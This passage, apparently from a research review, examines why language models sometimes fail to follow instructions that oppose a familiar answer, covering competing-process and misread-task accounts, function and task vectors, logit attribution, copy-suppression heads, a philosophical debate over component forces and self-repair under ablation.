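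An override could therefore happen because the instructed word has too little support, not only because the model fails to inhibit a habit. This fits a version of the competing-processes view in which partly separate processes support the new meaning and suppress the old one. It doesn't establish that view, since a single process that ties "small" to "big" could move both logits. The unrelated items also usually had a different instructed word, so the activation taken from them may have carried the wrong answer.

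Wang ran the patching only on antonyms, the one group in which the strength of the ordinary preference did not predict interference. The patching therefore cannot explain why stronger ordinary preferences interfere more in the other groups.

### Forbidden words

Some instructions name the thing they prohibit. People who try not to think of a white bear can find that the thought comes more easily. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B, using 17 concepts and 136 contexts such as "Describe an arctic environment." They added a sentence that instructed the model to include the concept, instructed it not to mention the concept, or did not refer to the concept.

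Models never used the forbidden words when the prompt prohibited them, but used them in 10.0% of responses when the prompt didn't mention them and in 48.3% when it asked for them. Responses written under the prohibition were still a little closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than responses to prompts that didn't mention it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.23). For instance, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

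The difference looked far larger inside the network. Probes for the concept separated the prohibited condition from the condition with no mention of it by up to d = 2.11 when the researchers averaged activations over all tokens. But a prompt that says "Do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", so this separation is unsurprising. A control that described the animal without naming it gave similar results, but a description also brings the concept into the prompt.

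The trace is weak evidence of a suppressed process pushing against the instruction. A single distribution conditioned on the whole prompt could also produce it, if naming a topic makes related words more probable and the prohibition makes only the name and its synonyms less probable. Ramnauth and Scassellati call their evidence correlational. They also did not find the stronger effect known from people. The concept was easiest to detect when the prompt asked for it, harder when the prompt prohibited it, and hardest when the prompt left it out. The study does establish that a model can follow an instruction perfectly by the usual test while the prohibited topic still slightly affects what it writes.

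### An instruction against a repeated pattern

A habit can also form within a single conversation. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested 13 models on conversations in which, for example, the user told the model to answer every question with "USA", but up to 50 inserted earlier turns showed the assistant answering "EU". With fixed answers like these, average compliance with the instruction ranged from 1% in Qwen3 235B to 99% in Llama 3.3 70B. It was 49% in Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% in GPT-5.2.

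Camassa and Shiller suggest that Llama's score might reflect an emphasis on system messages in its training. Balp-Straffon and colleagues' results make that unlikely, because Llama 3.3 70B was one of the models that followed the system message less often than in their single-message control. The instruction to answer "USA" came from the user, so perhaps these Llama models give unusual weight to user requests, which would explain both results.

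Training mattered in another way. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction in 87% of trials when the required answer was true or expressed a liking for being helpful, but in only 6% when the required and inserted answers were swapped. After the swap, the instruction conflicted with both the pattern in the conversation and the model's trained preferences. A simple contest between one habit and one instruction doesn't account for both.

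Models resisted the pattern better when the earlier turns were varied text, such as translations into the wrong language, than when they repeated one fixed answer. Either the variety of the text or the need to engage with each question could explain this. To separate the two, the researchers had three models sort questions into "science" and "humanities", which takes engagement but allows only two answers. Compliance was as fragile as with fixed answers. When the models had to write varied facts on a set topic unrelated to the question, they complied as well as on the real tasks or better.

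Camassa and Shiller propose that heads that copy repeated tokens compete with a more abstract representation of the task. This is a competing-processes account, but they examined only outputs and did not test it. Others could test it by disabling the copying heads. If the explanation is right, the model should follow the instruction again when the pattern is a single repeated word, and disabling the heads should help much less when the earlier answers share a language or style but few words.

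## Could an override be a misread task instead of a contest?

Camassa and Shiller's proposal assumes that a model forms some internal representation of its task. If it does, an override could happen without any contest over the answer. The model might represent the Memo Trap prompt as a request to finish a well-known saying and answer "fonder", which would be correct for that task but not for the one it was given.

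Farajidizaji and Raina describe something close to a misread task when they write that a disobedient model "falls back on a learned task prior". But they compared only outputs, so we can't tell from their results whether a model misidentified the task or identified it correctly and still gave the usual answer.

### Inferring the task from the text

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the idea a mathematical form. They wanted to explain *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", for instance, GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On their account, the model infers what kind of text it is reading and weights its predictions accordingly. If we call each kind of text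 a task, and use a sum where they use an integral, the formula is

p(y | x) = sum over tasks of p(y | task, x) · p(task | x)

Here x is the prompt and y is the next word. The first factor is the word's probability if the model were certain of the task. The second is the task's probability given the prompt, which by Bayes' rule depends on how common the task is and how probable the prompt would be under that task.

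Suppose that "finish the saying" has a prior probability of 0.9 and "obey the instruction" has 0.1, and that the prompt's wording is five times more likely under the second task. The weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Dividing each by their sum, 1.4, gives about 0.64 for finishing the saying and 0.36 for obeying. If each task almost always produces its own word, "fonder" gets about 64%, and a program that picks the most probable token overrides the instruction. For obeying to become the more probable task, the wording would have to be more than nine times more likely under it. KL-regularised training uses similar arithmetic, but here the update applies to tasks and is made anew for each prompt.

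An instruction can be evidence about the task, even though it is not evidence about the capital of Poland. A line such as "Write a quote that ends in 'heavy'" might come from a writing exercise, where a compliant answer follows, or from a jumbled web page, where the original saying follows despite the instruction.

Xie and colleagues proved their result for a simplified setting. They assumed that each training document comes from one of a family of hidden Markov models (random processes in which an unobserved state determines the next word) and that the language model has learned that mixture exactly. As examples accumulate in the prompt, the probability of the right task approaches one if the task differs enough from the others, even though a string of unrelated examples looks unlike any training document. Small networks they trained on this kind of artificial data did learn from examples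 in the prompt. Larger networks learned better from examples even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones. The theory doesn't explain this difference, and it doesn't cover post-training.

Like the formula for post-training, this one does not by itself specify a mechanism. It could explain overrides only if the network represents the task somewhere and that representation affects the answer.

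### Evidence, priors and steering

A model could average over the possible tasks, as in the formula, or use only the most probable one. In the example, averaging gives "fonder" a probability of 64%, while using only the most probable task gives it nearly 100%. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, tested for this difference by asking GPT-3.5 whether sequences of coin flips came from a random process. As a repeating pattern grew longer, its answer changed abruptly from a confident "random" to a confident "non-random". They took this as a sign that the model settles on one hypothesis.

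But averaging can produce abrupt swings too. If each further clue in the Memo Trap example is independent and equally strong, the probability of obeying rises from 10% to 36%, then 74%, then 93%. Real prompts may not supply independent clues. When Li and colleagues added an extra instruction to the Memo Trap prompt, three base models did no better. That result fits this account only if the extra instruction gave the model almost no new information about the task.

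Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a fuller version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They filled the prompt with up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions as, say, a psychopath would, which is behaviour that post-training suppresses. They also steered the model's activations towards the same persona. Their formula treats examples as evidence and steering as a change in the prior:

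log odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and b is the model's initial leaning. The researchers fitted b and the other constants to the model's average behaviour. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. In the Memo Trap example, the log odds of obeying are ln(1/9) + ln(5), or about −0.59, so steering that added more than 0.59 to the log odds would reverse the override.

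This is an impressive fit, but it doesn't favour a misread task over a contest. When the only answers are "yes" and "no", the log odds are the difference between two logits. Two separate processes that each added their own amount to that difference would satisfy the same equation. The method also covers only two-way choices, and steering had no clear effect in some other models, such as Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

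### Extracting a task from one prompt and inserting it in another

Stronger evidence that models represent tasks came from two groups in 2023. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted what they call a *function vector*. For the task of giving antonyms, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Give the model many prompts with example pairs of opposites and a new word to complete. Record each attention head's output at the last token and average it over the prompts.
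2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate anything.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. Measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
4. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the researchers chose 10 of 448.
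5. Add up those heads' average outputs for the antonym task. The sum is the function vector.

They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, on prompts that contained only a word and no examples. Over six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, so it seems to trigger a computation in the layers that follow rather than supply the answer directly.

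The antonym vector worked even when the prompt called for a synonym. After "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the vector and 52.7% of the time with it.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a simpler method. They gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and copied the residual stream at the last arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the state at its arrow with the copy. Models kept about 80 to 90% of their usual accuracy with the copy, but were right 10 to 20% of the time without it.

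In a further test, the researchers gave the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it performed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers still had access to the examples but mostly did not use them. However, replacing the whole state at the last position also removed any information from the examples that had built up there, so little remained to counteract the inserted vector.

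These are all small tasks, mostly with one-word answers. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports similar vectors in three Llama models for six tasks from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls the mechanism behind such vectors poorly understood, and conjectures that they are weighted sums of the examples in the prompt.

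### Instructions, examples and copying

The first function vectors came from examples, but an override involves an instruction. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) applied Todd and colleagues' procedure to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The resulting vectors raised accuracy on queries without instructions or examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, though for some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much.

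Vectors from instructions worked much better in post-trained models. In the OLMo-2 family, supervised fine-tuning and preference training each made them more effective, while the final stage of reinforcement learning changed little. When Davidson and colleagues inserted instruction vectors from post-trained models into the corresponding base models, three base models did nearly as well as their post-trained counterparts. Those base models could evidently do the tasks but lacked a strong enough representation of which task the instruction called for. Most models in the original Memo Trap contest had no instruction training, so a misread task is a plausible explanation for at least some of their failures.

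Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more in common between instructions and examples. They looked for heads whose output, passed through the unembedding, gives words that describe the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms or "cities" for capitals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these *lexical task heads* were the same for both kinds of prompt. This doesn't contradict the result of Davidson and colleagues, because they chose heads differently, by their effect on the answer. The new criterion was also lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words described the task on at least a tenth of the prompts. Like the memory and context heads, these heads don't have a fixed role. One gives "cities" when the task is to name a capital and "companies" when it is to name a manufacturer.

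Copying could account for in-context learning without any representation of a task. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that much of in-context learning depends on *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models. Removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads greatly reduced accuracy. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, but the researchers never saw the reverse.

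So copying a pattern and representing a task depend on largely different heads, as Camassa and Shiller's proposal requires. But none of Yin and Steinhardt's prompts set an instruction against a pattern, so their results don't show that the two compete.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

If models represent tasks, a misread task and a contest over the answer should look different inside the network. The two explanations would then lead to different predictions for a Memo Trap prompt that ends in "fonder".

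| What to measure | If the model misread the task | If the answers competed |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of the instructed task before the output | Weaker than on prompts where the model obeys | As strong as on prompts where the model obeys |
| Support for "heavy" inside the network | Little at any layer | Builds up but ends behind "fonder" |
| Effect of inserting the right task vector at its normal strength | Repairs the override | Little change until someone weakens the support for "fonder" |

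The order in which a model processes an instruction is at least compatible with a misreading. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, swapped activations between pairs of nearly identical prompts in Llama models. Swaps up to a certain layer changed the answer, while swaps after that layer mostly had no effect. They interpret this layer as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and begins to carry it out, so a misreading would have to occur before it.

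Yang and colleagues provide the best test of the first prediction. Prompts that led to wrong answers activated fewer lexical task heads, and more weakly, than prompts that led to right ones. In one failure that looks much like an override, the model is asked which company produces the Bluesmobile, a car from a film, and sometimes names the film, *The Blues Brothers*, instead of Dodge. The researchers suggest that the signal for the task was too weak to overcome free association. This supports the misreading account on ordinary tasks, but their prompts didn't tell the model to depart from a familiar answer.

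Evidence on the second prediction points more towards a contest. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. It used the word in 5% of samples where the word had been unlikely to begin with (a probability under 0.2), and in 44% where it had been very likely (0.8 or more). Rana then tracked the forbidden word through the 28 layers with the logit lens. Even when the model followed the instruction, the word's probability rose until a few layers from the end before falling. The probability kept rising when the model used the word. A model that follows the instruction therefore seems to compute the obvious word first and suppress it in the last few layers.

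Where the forbidden word had been very likely, the instruction lowered its probability by 0.90 in successes and 0.19 in failures, so it registered to some degree even when it failed. Part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure as a case where the word stayed probable. The model also attended equally to "Do not" in both cases, though attention shows only where information could flow. The failures were different in 62 prompts where the word had been unlikely. In these, the instruction raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41. Rana attributes this to priming, but it could also be called a misreading, in which the model treated the named word as a hint.

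Rana could not check whether an instructed word gained support and then lost, because a prohibition doesn't specify a correct answer. Wang's patching suggests that weak support for the instructed word can be part of the problem, which would fit either a misread task or a contest.

For the third prediction, Yang and colleagues took failed prompts and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with their averages from successful prompts. Scaling up these averages repaired some of the failures. In a separate control, activations from a related task, such as naming a country's currency when the task was to name its capital, did not have the same effect. The repair is therefore fairly specific to the task. But a strong enough signal might also override a rival process that a signal of normal strength would not, which is why the table specifies normal strength.

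*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that a steering vector can work without recreating a state the model normally computes from. A successful repair is therefore only weak evidence that a missing task representation caused the failure.

### When two tasks are active at once

A misreading and a contest, which the table treats as alternatives, could occur together if the network represents both the intended task and the misread one, and each pushes towards its own answer. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt and found that models can carry out more than one of them in superposition. Yang and colleagues likewise attribute some failures to a competing task that dilutes the signal of the right one. For instance, if examples that pair products with their makers could also be read as pairing products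 with their countries, components for the second task may become active too.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, deliberately created such conflicts. Models had to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which followed a different rule, such as one multiplication among additions. That example reduced accuracy by up to 58 percentage points, and by 16 on average across the paper's two tasks. When it turned a right answer from Qwen3-4B into a wrong one, the new answer followed that example's rule 81% of the time. Most of these errors were therefore correct applications of the wrong rule, as the misreading account predicts.

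These inferences were not good Bayesian ones, though. Accuracy fell even when seven of the eight examples agreed. If each example made its own rule five times likelier, seven examples against one would favour the majority rule by 5⁶ (15,625) to 1. The position of the conflicting example also mattered, although the order of the examples carried no information about the rule.

Linear probes detected both rules, most clearly in the early and middle layers. Jiao and colleagues also identified two groups of attention heads. Heads in the first group, found in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to one example and change their output sharply when that example changes. Heads in the second, found in late layers, reduce their support for the right rule when the odd example appears. Removing eight heads from the first group raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by a relative 11%, while removing eight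 random heads lowered it by 2%. In Qwen3-4B, removing heads from either group never raised accuracy by more than 2%.

Here the model misjudges the task because representations of two tasks both influence the result, so the misreading itself results from a contest. A misread task is an alternative to a contest only if the model settles on one task before it starts on the answer. When Jiao and colleagues asked for the name of the rule, both rules became probable only in the late layers, where the right one reached a probability of about 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22. Because these figures pool many prompts, they could come from a model that averages over both tasks or from one that settles on one rule for some prompts and the other rule for the rest.

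## Do contributions that are summed into one score compete?

When a network represents two tasks or two answers at once, it adds their effects on the next word in the same logits. On the competing-processes view, this sum settles a competition between them. A sceptic can reply that addition alone is not competition. Who is right depends on what counts as competition and on what happens in the network before the final sum.

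### How a logit splits into parts

Logit attribution works because the final vector is a sum. Normalisation divides this vector by a single number, its scale, and a token's logit is the dot product of the rescaled sum with the token's own vector in the unembedding. Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit splits up:

logit of "London" = (London's vector · part 1) / scale + (London's vector · part 2) / scale + …

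Subtracting the same expression for "Warsaw" gives each part's contribution to London's lead. (Some models also add a fixed offset, which becomes one more term.)

Each attention head can also be given its own term in the sum, though this is less obvious because programmers usually stack the outputs of a layer's heads and multiply the stack by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block, and adding the products gives exactly the same result, so each head in effect adds its own output to the residual stream.

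The split has two limits. The scale depends on the whole vector, so a change to one part also slightly changes every other part's term. More seriously, changing one part can change what later parts add, as Li and colleagues' combined interventions showed. In Ortu and colleagues' equations for GPT-2, this can happen even within a layer, because the MLP's input includes the same layer's attention output.

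### Two parts or one

Suppose one part of a model adds 2.0 to the logit of "Warsaw", another adds 2.5 to the logit of "London", and the rest of the model contributes equally to both. The logit of "London" is then 0.5 higher, which makes "London" exp(0.5), or about 1.65, times as probable as "Warsaw". If these are the only two possible words, "London" has a probability of 62%. It would have the same probability if a single part added 0.5 to its logit and the rest of the model contributed equally to both words.

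With a full vocabulary, the single part must also match the probabilities of all the other words, so it would have to add 2.5 to "London" and 2.0 to "Warsaw". One part can do that, so the output still doesn't show how many parts there were.

Each part of the sum can also be treated as a distribution of its own. Alone, the first part would give Warsaw 88% and London 12%, and the second would give London 92% and Warsaw 8%. Multiplying the unrounded probabilities for each word gives 0.067 for Warsaw and 0.110 for London, and dividing by their total gives 38% and 62% again. Adding logits is always equivalent to multiplying the parts' distributions and rescaling, because exp(a + b) equals exp(a) × exp(b). Machine-learning researchers call the rescaled product a *product of experts*.

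Averaging the two distributions instead of multiplying them, as a model might do when either of two tasks could fit the prompt, would give London only 52%. In a product, a factor that gives every word equal probability has no effect, and a factor that gives a word very low probability can almost rule it out alone. One can factor any distribution, even the output of a lookup table, into a product in endlessly many ways, so calling the factors "experts" doesn't show that they are separate judges who disagree.

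### What more competition could involve

Parts that push towards different words make *opposed contributions*. This is the weakest relation that anyone might call competition, and it is present in the example above. Psychologists have proposed models of choice in which the rivals interact, or in which the outcome depends on more than the sum of their contributions.

Gordon Logan and William Cowan described an *independent race* in 1984. A person has to press a key when a light comes on, unless a tone signals them to stop. The processes of going and stopping run separately, and whichever finishes first determines whether the person presses the key. If the key press takes 400 milliseconds and stopping takes 200, a tone 150 milliseconds after the light prevents the press, and a tone at 250 comes too late. Slowing the losing process further doesn't change the outcome, whereas any change to either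 part of a sum shifts the probabilities.

In *mutual inhibition*, each rival weakens the other. In Marius Usher and James McClelland's 2001 model, evidence for each option accumulates in its own unit, and active units inhibit their rivals. As a simplified example, suppose London's unit receives 2.5 and Warsaw's 2.0, and each is reduced by half of the other's activity. They settle at 2.0 and 1.0, since 2.5 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 2.0 and 2.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0. The gap doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, which would give London 73% instead of 62%.

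Processes can also compete for a *shared limited resource*, as two programs do for a processor's time. Neither acts on the other directly, but whatever one uses is unavailable to the other.

Removing the part that favours Warsaw would have a different effect on London's support in each case.

| Kind of competition | London's support after someone removes Warsaw's |
|---|---|
| Opposed contributions | Stays at 2.5 |
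| Independent race | Finishes at the same time as before, now without a rival |
| Mutual inhibition | Rises from 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Shared limited resource | Rises if London takes up what Warsaw had used |

A standard transformer has no race of the kind Logan and Cowan described within a single token. It runs all its layers before the next token is chosen, so no part can end the computation by finishing early. Timing can still matter, as it did when models identified a picture too late to suppress a remembered fact, but in that case the delay changed the size of a contribution to the score.

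### Opposed contributions in ordinary recall

Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with one layer of attention and no MLPs is close to a sum of predictors. One predictor uses only the current word and might follow "Barack" with "Obama". Each attention head adds another, which adjusts the prediction using an earlier word. Because no head receives another head's output, heads can push the prediction in opposite directions but cannot inhibit each other.

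Full-sized models are more complicated, but Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found much the same pattern when Pythia-2.8b recalls facts. After "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component raise the logit of "Italy":

- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- *Relation heads* attend to "country" and promote many countries, with no special preference for the right one.
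- *Mixed heads* attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLPs at the last position promote many countries.

Chughtai and colleagues call recall *additive* if several components each raise the score of the right answer, differ in what else they promote, and together favour the right answer even where some of them alone would not. Their toy example is a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and a constant 1.5 counts against "true". The number 6 scores 0.5 and passes, while 4 and 9 each score −0.5 and fail.

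Subject heads and relation heads oppose each other on the wrong answers. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to both "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 to both "Italy" and "Spain". The two groups rank Rome and Spain in opposite orders, but "Italy" totals 4 and gets 79% of the probability among the three. Either group alone would leave "Italy" tied with a wrong answer. So opposed contributions are part of how the model gets the fact right, and finding them after an override is weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

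The subject heads also promote irrelevant facts. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". A component can therefore raise the score of a familiar word just because a name appeared in the prompt, and other components may outweigh it without suppressing it.

The evidence for independence in this model is reasonably good. Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads and found no drop in performance on average, which suggests that those heads don't depend on the subject. However, their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted a fact as known if the answer was among the model's top ten words. Relation heads also seemed to depend more on the subject in larger models.

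### Resources that the parts have to share

A transformer has shared limits in at least three places. The most familiar is the softmax at the output, where one word can gain probability only if others lose it. But the softmax is applied after every component has contributed. Its limit also applies to every prediction, including those where nothing in the network favours a second answer, so it isn't evidence of a conflict.

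Attention is a better candidate for competition, since a head that attends more to one word in the prompt must attend less to the rest. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested whether this limit explains a common error in the N-back task, where a letter counts as a match if the same letter appeared N places earlier. Fifteen models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters often answered "match" when the same letter had appeared N−1 or N+1 places earlier instead.

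One explanation is that attention spreads from the right letter to its neighbours. The other is that the heads find the right letter, but the content of other letters still affects the decision. When the models missed a real match, their most important heads attended more to a neighbouring letter than to the right one on only 7 to 16% of trials, depending on N. On 27 to 43% of misses, the heads' outputs favoured the correct answer, but later layers lost it.

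Gong measured the effect of interventions with d′, a measure of how well a model's responses separate matches from non-matches, where 0 is chance.

| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the attention of the top three heads | +0.05 |
| Remove half of the other letters' identity | +0.60 |
| Remove a random set of directions of the same size | −0.03 |
| Remove the right letter's identity | −1.54 |

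Sharpening a head can remove only the unwanted content that head supplies, and many heads supply some. In Gong's simplified model of the decision, the wanted signal and the unwanted content are summed, and errors occur when the unwanted part is too large. If that is right, the limited resource matters less here than addition does. But on false matches, the important heads did attend mostly to a neighbour, typically the misleading letter. Gong attributes this to heads that attend to a letter based on its identity, and a linear probe could usually still detect from the model's activations that the letter was in the wrong place.

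N-back involves no instruction that opposes a habit, so the balance could be different in an override. In experiments, shifting attention from a user's request to a developer's had much larger effects than Gong's sharpening.

Normalisation is the third shared limit. Suppose a component writes a large vector that favours neither London nor Warsaw but doubles the scale of the sum. After normalisation, London's lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 and its share falls from 62% to 56%. London still leads because dividing every part by the same positive number can't change which total is larger, although a fixed offset could change the order in models that have one. Normalisation before earlier layers can do more than shrink a lead, because it affects what their components receive and so may change what they do.

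### A head that opposes another part's prediction

The clearest case of one component acting against another comes from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*. They studied head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that later turned out to favour "Apple" by lowering "Google". Take the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Components in earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", a word that already appears in the prompt.
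2. L10H7 receives the residual stream, which now contains that prediction, and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The researchers checked the last two steps in the head's weights. For about 96% of the vocabulary, a prediction of a word matched that word more strongly than any other word the head might attend to. For about 85%, attending to a word made it one of the ten words whose logits the head lowered most. On ordinary web text, they then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of its effect on the output distribution.

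This goes beyond opposed contributions, because the size of the head's push depends on what earlier layers predict. If they do not predict "love", the head lowers it much less. Removing an early component can therefore also weaken whatever opposes it, which complicates ablation. But the inhibition runs only one way, because L10H7 is in a later layer than the components it opposes, and its output can't reach them while the model is processing the same token. Mutual inhibition would need several layers, with components for each word alternately suppressing predictions of the other word. A transformer could in principle do this, but copy suppression doesn't require it.

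The opposition is also useful, since the head lowers the model's average prediction error. Removing its direct effect changes GPT-2 from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues leave open why training produces such heads. They found similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs of them in Pythia, but did not identify a detailed mechanism in either.

Copy suppression suggests a prediction about overrides that the paper describing it did not test. In the Memo Trap, the prompt contains "heavy" but not "fonder". If earlier layers had begun to predict "heavy", the requested word, a head like L10H7 would lower its score and make an override more likely. The same head should help the model comply when an instruction forbids a word by name.

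Newer models combine addition with suppression. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. At every step, MLPs in the middle and later layers raised the logits of all three answers, including those already given. From about layer 28, attention to the earlier answers lowered their logits, and MLPs strengthened the effect.

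To see how the MLPs used the earlier answers, Yan and Jia blocked attention from the last position to those words and measured how the MLPs' outputs changed. They analysed only lists in which all three answers were right, such as 122 of Llama's 168 lists of cities, so the results describe successful suppression. An override might involve the same mechanism working too weakly, or something else.

### The dispute over component forces

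Philosophers of physics have argued about a similar case, the sum of forces on a body. Gravity pulls two bodies together while their electric charges push them apart, but each body moves in only one direction. Cartwright argues in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* that only the resultant force occurs. People add forces when they calculate, but "Nature does not 'add' forces". A body pulled equally to the left and right stays where it is, and Cartwright finds it implausible that the body has been caused to move several feet each way.

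Lewis Creary replied in 1981 that the component forces are real and the resultant is the mathematical fiction. In his account, one set of laws determines which forces the masses and charges produce, and another determines how a body moves under all of them together. Cartwright finds this plausible for forces but points out that mechanics is unusual in having a general rule for combining causes. Transformers have such a rule for the last step, where contributions are added, but no comparably simple rule for how a change in an early layer will alter later ones.

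*The Causal Argument Against Component Forces* (Wilson 2009) finds gaps in Cartwright's argument but defends its conclusion. The resultant force is enough to produce the motion, and so are the component forces together. If both exist and are distinct, every such motion has two complete causes, which seems absurd. Wilson rejects the components rather than the resultant because Newton's second law is most naturally read as referring to a single force, and because people seem to feel a single force when several influences act on them.

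An obvious objection is that when two evenly matched people arm-wrestle, the resultant force on each hand is zero both before and during the contest, yet the contest feels quite different from the moment before. Component forces would explain the difference, but Wilson answers that something else could too, such as the energy stored in the compressed hands.

Wilson's main argument doesn't carry over to transformers. A head's output is a list of numbers that the computer calculates before adding it to anything, and the total is another such list. The parts produce the total and the total produces the logits, so there is one chain of causes and no duplication. Wilson considers a chain like this for forces and rejects it, because a component force acting alone can move a body directly. A head can't affect the output directly, because even if every other component wrote zeros, the head's contribution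 would still reach the logits through the residual stream.

### Is the sum only bookkeeping?

Someone who accepts that heads exist can still regard splitting the score between them as an accounting choice. Only the total reaches the softmax, and London's lead of 0.5 could be 2.5 minus 2.0 or 100.5 minus 100. The contributions can also be divided further, as Chughtai and colleagues do when they split mixed heads into what each head takes from the subject and what it takes from the relation. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that interact with it, would not change the model's behaviour. On this view, the split may be convenient, but nothing in the network corresponds to a contest between the contributions.

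Removing parts of the network can show whether their contributions compete. If separate parts add 2.5 to "London" and 2.0 to "Warsaw", removing Warsaw's part raises London from 62% to 92%. If one part produces the whole lead of 0.5, removing it leaves the two words at 50% each. Describing the lead as the difference between contributions of 100.5 and 100 is wrong unless removing some part of the network changes the lead by about that much. Gong's experiments provide this kind of evidence. Removing the other letters' identity helped, removing the right letter's identity did serious damage, and removing random directions did almost nothing.

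So the parts of a sum can be real causes, and two strong, balanced parts roughly correspond to the arm-wrestlers. This shows that the contributions are opposed, but some people will still not want to call that competition. To show inhibition, researchers would also have to find that removing one part changes the strength of the other, as McDougall and colleagues did for one-way inhibition.

Even if the parts are real causes, it is hard to divide responsibility among them. Massin defends the reality of both component and resultant forces in *The Composition of Forces*, and imagines Tybalt pushing Romeo towards a cliff with a force of 20 newtons while Juliet pulls him back with 10. Dividing each force by the resultant of 10 makes Tybalt 200% responsible for the fall and Juliet −100%. Massin concludes that Juliet's force made a difference to Romeo's motion but did not contribute to it, because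 it cancelled half of Tybalt's force and only the remainder moved Romeo.

The same calculation for London's lead gives 500% and −400%, so reporting a head's share of a small lead is misleading when large contributions nearly cancel. Massin's distinction also applies to a failed instruction. In Rana's experiments, forbidding a very likely word lowered its probability somewhat even when the model still used it. The instruction made a difference to the distribution but contributed nothing to the word that came out.

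## What does self-repair do to the search for rival processes?

Removing part of a network can show whether it was opposing another part, but the result is hard to interpret if the remaining parts change their output in response. Suppose "fonder" leads "heavy" by 2 logits in the Memo Trap, and one head adds 2 to the logit of "fonder". When researchers remove that head, the logit falls by only 0.6, because later parts now add 1.4 more.

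| | Logit of "fonder" | Logit of "heavy" | Probability of "fonder" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 14 | 12 | 88% |
| Head removed, all other outputs held fixed | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Head removed, later parts free to respond | 13.4 | 12 | 80% |

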